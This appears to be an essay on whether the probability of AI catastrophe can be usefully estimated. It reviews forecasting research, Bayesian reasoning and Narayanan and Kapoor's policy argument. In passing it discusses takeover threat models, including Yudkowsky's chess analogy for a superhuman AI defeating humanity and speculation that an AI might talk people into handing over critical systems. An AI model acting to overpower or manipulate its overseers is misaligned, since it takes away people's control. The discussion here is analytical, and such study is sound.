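Such a story undermines forecasts less than it seems to. Suppose a mathematician has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the crucial idea on any working day. On any given day she would be right to expect no success, even on the day she succeeds. But over a year of 250 working days, her chance of success is 1 − (499/500)²⁵⁰, or about 39%. If ten mathematicians work on ten unrelated problems with the same odds, we should expect about four solutions, and the chance of none is below 1%. We could forecast their rate of progress fairly well without knowing what any of them will think of.

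The weak point is the 1 in 500 figure. Someone might base it on a record of similar problems, but some problems need an idea that nobody will have for centuries. How well people have predicted when new technologies would arrive is a separate question, which we can answer only by checking their past forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* grants that technology forecasts are "notoriously unreliable" but rejects as extreme the view that we should do without prediction altogether.

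The effects of a discovery are easiest to foresee when we define the discovery by what it does. If scientists find a cheap vaccine that fully prevents malaria, fewer children will die of malaria, whatever is in the vaccine. It is much harder to predict how the extra survivors will change their countries' politics. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl, who thought that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar point about AI by comparing it to the printing press, whose first users could not have foreseen its wider consequences.

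Some effects of AI are easier to foresee than others. If a machine can do most office work as well as a person and more cheaply, we can expect many employers to want it. It is harder to foresee whether wages will eventually rise or fall, because that also depends on what people invent in response.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has argued that we can foresee some results of an intelligence greater than our own. In a 2008 essay he imagined the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. He is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves and would guess the same move for both in any position, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

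Chess ratings let anyone make such a forecast. In the common Elo system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than her opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points, her expected score is about 0.91. A person who has never played chess can work this out.

Yudkowsky's chess example is a good reply to someone who says that AI could not defeat humanity because nobody can explain exactly how it would. A beginner playing Kasparov could not explain beforehand how he would lose. But the example assumes several things about AI that we do not know.

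We know that Kasparov wants to win, and he can win only if his opponent loses. If a friend is driving us through a strange city to the airport, we can predict that we will get there without knowing which streets he will take. If we don't know where he is going, we can infer from his skill only that he will probably reach his destination. The chess argument therefore supports the conclusion that a far more capable AI would tend to achieve its aims. To conclude that this would be a disaster for us, we also need evidence that its aims would conflict with ours.

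Chess also has fixed rules, and both players start with equal forces. A strong player who starts without her queen may lose to a much weaker one, and a new AI system might likewise begin with little money, equipment or legal power. On the other hand, a very intelligent machine might invent a weapon, whereas a chess player cannot invent a new piece. Unlike chess players, people can also choose not to build the machine, or limit what it can reach.

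The ratings come from thousands of past games. People have no such record against machines that outperform them at nearly everything. Without one, we can still say that a large enough advantage in ability would probably decide a conflict, but not how large it would have to be, or how much it would help against an opponent with more resources.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that in many important decisions people cannot even list what might happen. A game of chess, by contrast, can end only in a win, a loss or a draw. Their claim is stronger than Knight's, because his manufacturer knew what might become of the new factory but not how likely each outcome was.

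Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with new drugs, where regulators worry about familiar harms such as liver damage. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so the main unknown is how often a drug will cause it. With the most advanced AI, many of the possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them, and people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones.

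Unforeseen knowledge is a problem for any estimate built from a fixed list. Grossi (2025) warns of the philosophical limitations of "linear" models of AI risk in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a layered model. A model that estimates the chance of disaster by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails leaves out any safeguard invented later and any danger that bypasses them all.

Savage saw a limit of this kind in his own theory of decisions. Walker reminds Deutsch that Savage thought it suited only "small worlds", where a person can consider the possible consequences of her choices before she acts. In a large world, she has to leave some decisions until they arise.

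Bayesians usually reply that we can reserve some probability for "something else", as with Shackle's sixth possibility. They call this a catch-all hypothesis. It would at least have helped the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that the most important fundamental laws of physics were all known, and that the chance of new discoveries replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum theory soon replaced them. Deutsch treats this as a failure of prophecy, since Michelson could not have imagined either theory. But a colleague who couldn't imagine them either could have made a much better forecast by giving a 30% chance that something would replace the known laws.

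A catch-all hypothesis is harder to use once evidence arrives, because Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a company releases an AI system and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is safe, a 30% chance that it is dangerous in a way people already understand, and a 10% chance of something else. The system operates for a year without a serious accident. The company thinks the likelihood of this is 95% if the system is safe and 20% if it is dangerous in the familiar way. It has no good way to choose the likelihood for "something else", and that choice affects the updated probabilities of all three hypotheses.

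| Likelihood of a quiet year under "something else" | Safe | Dangerous in a known way | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 95% | 79% | 8% | 13% |

A year without accidents almost rules out an unknown danger that would have caused them immediately, but it makes a danger that would stay hidden for years slightly more likely than before.

The likelihood is hard to set because "something else" is a collection of theories and not a theory. In principle, its likelihood is an average over all of them:

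P(E | something else) = Σ P(Tᵢ | something else) × P(E | Tᵢ),

where E is the evidence and each Tᵢ is a theory that nobody has thought of. The company would need to know what each theory implies and how probable it is compared with the others. Deutsch makes a related objection, which *The worldview of David Deutsch* quotes. "The sun is powered by nuclear fusion" is an explanation, but its negation "is not an explanation at all". It therefore gives no definite answer about what astronomers should expect to see.

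Bayesians can partly avoid the problem by comparing only the hypotheses they have listed. In every row of the table, "safe" is 9.5 times as probable as "dangerous in a known way" before rounding. The ratio started at 2, and the evidence multiplied it by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. This calculation doesn't use the likelihood under "something else". The company can learn which of its two theories is more probable, but it can't turn that comparison into an overall probability that the system is safe.

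We can also ask a question whose answers cover every possibility, including developments that nobody has imagined. For example, humanity will either still exist in 2100 or not. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the extinction scenarios she has listed, 75% to listed scenarios in which humanity survives, and 20% to everything else. The total risk of extinction is then between 5%, if none of the unlisted scenarios ends in extinction, and 25%, if all of them do. She may have no good reason to choose a number within that range, but if her three figures are sound, she can rule out both 1% and 60%.

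She could narrow the range by thinking of more scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and that insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government set a precedent in 2024 when it asked insurers to price an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to work independently, which should help, since the author of a vivid scenario may find it more plausible than it is. Each new scenario lets the groups move some probability from the catch-all to a definite cause. But when the writers stop finding new scenarios, they cannot tell whether few remain or they have just run out of ideas.

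## How accurate forecasts of politics and technology have been

Forecasters who know they have not thought of everything may still be right often enough to be worth consulting. Several research groups have tested this by grading past forecasts about politics and technology. Their results matter most for the claim that nobody can usefully estimate the chance of an AI treaty or an AI catastrophe. They do not affect the more radical claim that such events have no probability.

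To show skill, a forecaster has to score better than simple rules that require no knowledge of the particular events. Saying 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, but that is easy to beat when the events are rare. If one event in ten happens, always saying 0% scores 0.10, and always giving the base rate of 10% scores 0.09.

### Political forecasts over months and years

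Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. The forecasts came from a larger project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who published its main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In most of that project, specialists gave probabilities for events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists struggled to do better in their own fields than people from other fields did, and to beat base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject.

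Critics have often exaggerated Tetlock's results into the claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which he did not find. The results also count against the view that nobody can estimate political probabilities, because a base rate is itself an estimate, and it did about as well as the experts. This is a good reason to distrust an expert's confidence, but not to give up on forecasting.

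IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, later paid for a much larger test. From 2011 to 2015, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most of the events were between a month and a year away. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

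Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. They found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Someone would win a tournament even if everyone were guessing, but winners who had only been lucky should fall back towards the average the following year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these forecasters remained highly accurate, across hundreds of questions, for two years in a row.

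People could also learn to forecast better. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. This gain is modest, but worthwhile for so little training. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, and a 10% improvement would lower that to 0.225. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect that score if she could sort the same events into those with a 66% chance and those with a 34% chance.

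The tournaments are strong evidence that some people can usefully estimate what governments and armies will do within a year. They are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast an AI treaty with a ten-year deadline, and weaker still that anyone can estimate a small chance of disaster. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, so even a superforecaster's record is no evidence that she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

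### Forecasts graded after 25 years

For the longest forecasts in Tetlock's project, 13 people answered questions in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those who took part in 1997 also answered 40 questions about the chance that war, negotiation or secession would change various national borders. The answers were known by 2022. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Over 25 years, the answer was yes to 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

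Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters, and compared both groups with a rule that always gave the base rate. The table shows their Brier scores.

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
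| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rule had an unfair advantage, since it used frequencies that nobody could have known until the period was over. People still forecast better than the rule, except on nuclear weapons over five years, when almost nothing happened. The nuclear specialists did best. They gave an average chance of 72% to countries that tested a weapon within 25 years and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists did no better than non-specialists on questions about borders.

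The scores get worse with time partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes the rule's score worse too. A fairer measure of skill is how much lower the forecasters' error was than the rule's. On borders, it was about a third lower at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was two thirds lower at 10 years and half as large at 25. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend in the scores and estimated that the border forecasts would become no better than giving every event a 50% chance soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. These projections rest on three data points per group, and giving every event a 50% chance is a very poor way to forecast rare events.

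The difference between the subjects makes sense, because a country that wants a nuclear weapon has to solve engineering problems that physicists understand well, and specialists knew which governments were working on them. Nobody has an equally good theory of when a region will break away. Forecasting an AI treaty seems more like forecasting border changes, since a treaty depends more on what governments want than on what their engineers can do.

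Sceptics can fairly complain that the task was easy, because the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, the period was fairly calm, and some countries, such as Sweden, were obvious ones to rule out. Tetlock and colleagues accept most of this. But the nuclear specialists were still more accurate than the other forecasters when the researchers counted only the three countries that did test weapons, and again when they added Iran and other suspected cases. A bigger worry is that the study had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The study refutes the claim that political forecasts are always worthless beyond five years, but it does not show how often they are useful.

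The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average estimates were 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

We have only one history to observe, so we cannot tell whether the specialists understood the danger better or were lucky. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through 25 years without one would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The Bayes factor in favour of a risk near zero, compared with 5% a year, is therefore only about 1/0.28, or 3.6. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the 5% risk a 22% chance of being correct. Researchers could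 grade the nuclear-weapons forecasts because they had dozens of countries to compare, but they have only one case for a catastrophe that would happen to everyone at once.

### The cost of technology

Some technology forecasts need no expert judgement. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a method that extends recent trends in cost. Their best example is solar panels, whose cost fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. The price of coal, by contrast, rose and fell over 150 years without any lasting trend.

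They assumed that costs follow a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y* this year = *y* last year + μ + shock.

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. Because the changes are measured in logarithms, a 10% fall counts the same whether the technology is cheap or expensive. The shock is random, with a typical size of *K*. For solar panels, μ was about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year, and *K* was about 0.15. The shock in an ordinary year could therefore easily be larger than the average fall.

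Shocks in this model never fade. If a shortage of materials makes panels 15% dearer than expected this year, the model starts next year from the higher price. A forecaster also has to estimate the drift from past data, and any mistake in it affects every year of her forecast. If she uses the last *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost after τ years is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

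The τ comes from the shocks, which pile up steadily. The τ²/*m* comes from the mistaken drift, and it grows much faster.

| Years ahead | Error from shocks | Error from drift, using 5 yearly changes | Error from drift, using 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 25 |

All the errors in the table are in units of *K*². If a forecaster has only five yearly changes to work from, chance causes most of the error in her forecast for next year, but misjudging the trend causes most of the error in her forecast for 20 years from now. More data helps her most with distant forecasts.

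To test the method, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at various dates in the past and forecast costs for up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A year of fast progress seems more likely to be followed by another. When they added this effect to the model, it fitted well, though they had chosen the strength of the effect to match the errors. More than 11 years ahead, there were signs that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

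They then used the improved model, with data up to 2013, to forecast the price of solar panels in 2030, and gave a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013. Their formula implies a median price of about $0.15 per watt and a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. That range is too wide for a manufacturer to budget around, but useful to a government deciding whether to expect cheaper solar power. Experts have sometimes done far worse, for decades underestimating the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three.

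The choice of technologies makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop. Technologies that failed early are also unlikely to have long cost records. So the study shows how well progress continues in technologies that do improve, but not how likely a new technology is to improve.

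Another popular method uses Wright's law, under which costs fall as the total number of units ever made rises. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with extending the cost trend over time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them adds little reassurance.

These results weaken a broad version of the argument from new knowledge. Making solar panels cheaper took many ideas that nobody had in 1956, but someone who could not have guessed any of them could still have forecast the price fairly well. But the method works only once a technology is on sale, so forecasters cannot use it to predict when engineers will first build a machine that does something no machine can do today, or what people will do with it.

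### Old predictions about inventions

We could learn how well people predict when new inventions will arrive by grading predictions from decades ago. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews attempts to do this and finds little to learn from them. Open Philanthropy, a research funder now called Coefficient Giving, had also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018, but its results were hard to learn from too.

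Vague wording makes forecasts hard to grade, but even precise ones can be difficult. The review quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was a little over 6.1 billion. A grader could call the forecast a success because the total was within 4%, or a failure because the population grew by about 50% rather than 55%. If the forecaster had given a range and a probability, graders would not have to choose between these two readings.

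Other predictions are precise but impossible to check. The information may be secret or lost, or the agency that collected it may have stopped. Graders have to leave these predictions out, which can badly distort the results. If a researcher finds 1,000 old predictions, can grade only 300, and finds that 40% of those came true, the success rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 700 came true. Lists of famous predictions are even worse, because people tend to remember predictions that were strikingly right or strikingly wrong.

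A success rate also doesn't measure skill. Someone who predicted in 1975 that cars would still have wheels in 2000 was right, but anyone could have predicted that. Unless forecasts include probabilities or can be compared with a rule's predictions, a grader can't tell whether the forecasters had good judgement or easy questions. These studies therefore leave open whether anyone can usefully predict the date of an invention 20 or 30 years ahead, and they give neither side much support.

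### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most thorough attempt to apply these methods to AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people debated one another and revised their forecasts between June and October 2022. They were superforecasters and experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and about 30 of them were AI experts. Their questions ranged from the next few years to the end of the century.

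Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts about extinction, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, and for persuading them. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards them for predicting a mistake that many participants share.

*AI as Normal Technology* reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts also disagreed widely with each other, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap because few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

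Nobody can grade those estimates, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
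|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. On the Olympiad, for example, they gave the outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because the same few years of rapid improvement in language models probably explain all of them. If we treat them as one surprise, the Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is somewhere between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65.

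The experts were also too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI well but climate technology badly. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

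Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

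This is mixed evidence for the claim that nobody can estimate such things usefully. The forecasts were far better than an ordinary person's guesses, so it would be odd to call them useless. But a sceptic can correctly reply that simply extending past trends would have done at least as well on these questions. That method would not work for extinction, which has no trend to extend.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would reveal whose long-term estimates to trust. They found no such link. The participants who had done best by 2025 were not consistently more worried or less worried about extinction than those who had done worst, so the results gave no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. (Whether a forecaster's skill on ordinary questions would carry over to extinction at all is a further problem.)

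### AI questions that nobody has graded yet

Someone who learned from the benchmark results that AI was advancing faster than she had thought may still not know how much to change her estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will build very powerful AI this century, and a 2% chance of extinction if they do. Leaving aside other ways AI could cause extinction, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%, which is close to the superforecasters' median. If she becomes certain from the benchmark results that very powerful AI will be built this century, her estimate rises to 2%. It cannot go higher unless she also raises her estimate of the chance of extinction if such AI is built, and none of the graded forecasts concerned that chance.

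The AI questions graded so far are mostly about benchmark scores and dates, and those about other technologies are mostly about costs and quantities. Forecasts of AI's effects on society are harder to find. Some of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and how much of the American economy is software and information services. Even then, researchers will have to work out how much of any change AI caused. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

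## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe should guide public policy

Politicians are already hearing estimates of AI catastrophe that nobody can check for accuracy. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that a whistleblower at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. A legislator who believed that figure would have reason to support almost any restriction on AI.

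In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe should not guide policy, because the existing ones are too unreliable and too poorly justified for a government to rely on when it limits what people may do. They "largely agree" with Scott Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting AI catastrophe.

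In 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they call current estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about AI.

### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

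1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject.
2. If it restricts them because of an estimated risk, it has to explain why anyone should trust the estimate.
3. A forecaster can support an estimate with a record of similar events, a theory of how the event would come about, or her own judgement.
4. There are no events similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
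5. No theory of such an extinction is good enough to yield a probability.
6. Forecasters' judgements differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody can check whose are best.
7. Therefore, no existing estimate can justify restricting AI.

Steps 1 and 2 are about what governments owe their citizens, while steps 3 to 6 are about the quality of the estimates. A critic could accept either part and reject the other.

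### Past cases and theories

Even ordinary political events rarely have an obvious reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done. A forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons help in politics, but they think none of the classes proposed for extinction caused by AI helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

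A commenter on the essay suggested meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as another reference class. These cases might help predict who would win a conflict between people and a more capable AI, but not how likely such a conflict is. They also differ from the AI case because the Aztecs did not design the Spanish or decide when they would arrive.

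A good theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing he does not know is which bust contains it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power a human-level AI system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind these estimates tenuous and add that the method does not address loss of control.

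The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses the classification to produce rough estimates of the probability of doom. Such estimates depend heavily on their inputs. As an invented example, suppose humanity has four ways to survive and is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90% chance of failing if the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%.

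We have no theory for deciding which of those inputs is closer to the truth, so step 5 seems right for now. But readers can use a model like this to see which input they disagree with. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to publish a clear explanation of their process and evidence, so that policymakers can judge it.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the most worried quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at least 100 times as high as the least worried quarter of superforecasters did. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might talk people into handing over critical systems, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

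The blogger titotal explains how such large differences can arise in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. One piece of evidence is a survey of American graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. A follow-up survey first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

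People seem to start from whatever numbers the question brings to mind. Asking for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 100, while asking for odds suggests the chances of winning a lottery or being struck by lightning. At least one of the median answers to the two versions must be wrong by a factor of several hundred, and both may be. The effect may be smaller for experts, since members of the public had probably thought little about extinction before, but experts also have no firm figure to rely on.

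People can also overestimate the probability of a rare event by trying to be humble. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his estimate about 700 times too high.

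Breaking a forecast into steps can cause an error in the other direction. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump would have to survive six stages and Silver gave him a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives one stage may be much more likely to survive the next. With a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each of the other five, Trump's overall chance would have been 16%. Someone who multiplies the chances of several steps towards an AI disaster can make the same mistake.

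More data does not always solve the problem. Researchers have recorded the deaths in over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and attacks become less frequent in a regular pattern as the number of deaths rises. titotal extended that pattern to an attack that would kill everyone and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years. The largest attack in the data killed thousands, so the estimate depends on the pattern holding for attacks millions of times larger. If the line on a graph of frequency against deaths curved down very slightly, the estimate could be 1,000 times lower.

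titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz agrees. In a passage that The Irish Times quotes, she writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks that the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.38%, are probably closer to the truth than forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. (The two figures concern different outcomes and deadlines, which explains part of the gap.) If she can judge that one is closer, she isn't completely clueless. The disagreement shows that many forecasters must be badly wrong, but some could still have better reasons than others.

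Averaging the estimates would help only if the errors went in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. This is good evidence against the theory Alexander is disputing, that AI companies invented the worry to boost their stock, but people who expect AI to be powerful may still be more likely to become AI researchers.

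Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they blame scoring rules for inflated estimates. They think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. But as they explain in a footnote, her expected score is best when she reports the mean. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The mean is 0.37%, which is above the middle value, but it is also her overall probability that the event will happen, so she isn't exaggerating when she reports it.

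### Whether a track record can expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record would reveal which forecasters exaggerate tiny risks. If they are right, governments cannot use scores to decide which of these forecasters to ignore. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the true chance is 0.2%. By their estimate, each would need a record of about a hundred million events before we could be 95% sure that the first had the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion events for the Brier score.

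The numbers are this large because the two people forecast "two different sets of events". One forecaster may get a better score because her events were easier to predict, and this luck hides the tiny effect of the 1% floor. If both forecasters answered the same questions, as competitors in a tournament usually do, they would give identical answers to every question with a true probability above 1%, and those questions would add nothing to the difference between their scores.

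Narayanan and Kapoor did not calculate what happens when both forecasters face the same events, so the following derivation is not theirs. Call the floor ε, and take an event with a true probability *p* below ε. If the event happens, the cautious forecaster scores better by ln(ε/*p*), because she gave it a higher chance. If it doesn't happen, the perfect forecaster scores better by about ε − *p*. For small probabilities, the perfect forecaster's expected lead is therefore about

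ε − *p* − *p* ln(ε/*p*).

The average of this over all values of *p* between 0 and ε is ε − ε/2 − ε/4, or ε/4. The variance of the lead, which measures how much luck can change it, comes almost entirely from the rare events that do happen. It is about the average of *p*(ln(ε/*p*))², which is also ε/4.

After *n* such events, the perfect forecaster has an expected lead of *n*ε/4, with a standard deviation of √(*n*ε/4). If the total lead roughly follows a bell curve, she is 95% likely to be ahead once her expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. This requires

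*n*ε/4 = 1.645², or *n* ≈ 11/ε.

With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,100 events. If the true probabilities range from 0 to 1, only one event in a hundred falls below the floor, so the total is about 11/ε², or 110,000. The same method works for the Brier score.

| Events that the forecasters answer | Needed with logarithmic score | Needed with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
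| Same events, all probabilities | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, all with probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

Narayanan and Kapoor left constant factors out of their estimates. Including them would raise their figure of a hundred million to about two billion, so sharing the events matters even more than the table suggests. But the bell-curve approximation is not very accurate for 1,100 events, because only five or six of them would happen. An exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400.

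Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If she did this for 300 unrelated events, she would expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none would. If her 1% were correct, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call systematic exaggeration of small risks "simply empirically undetectable".

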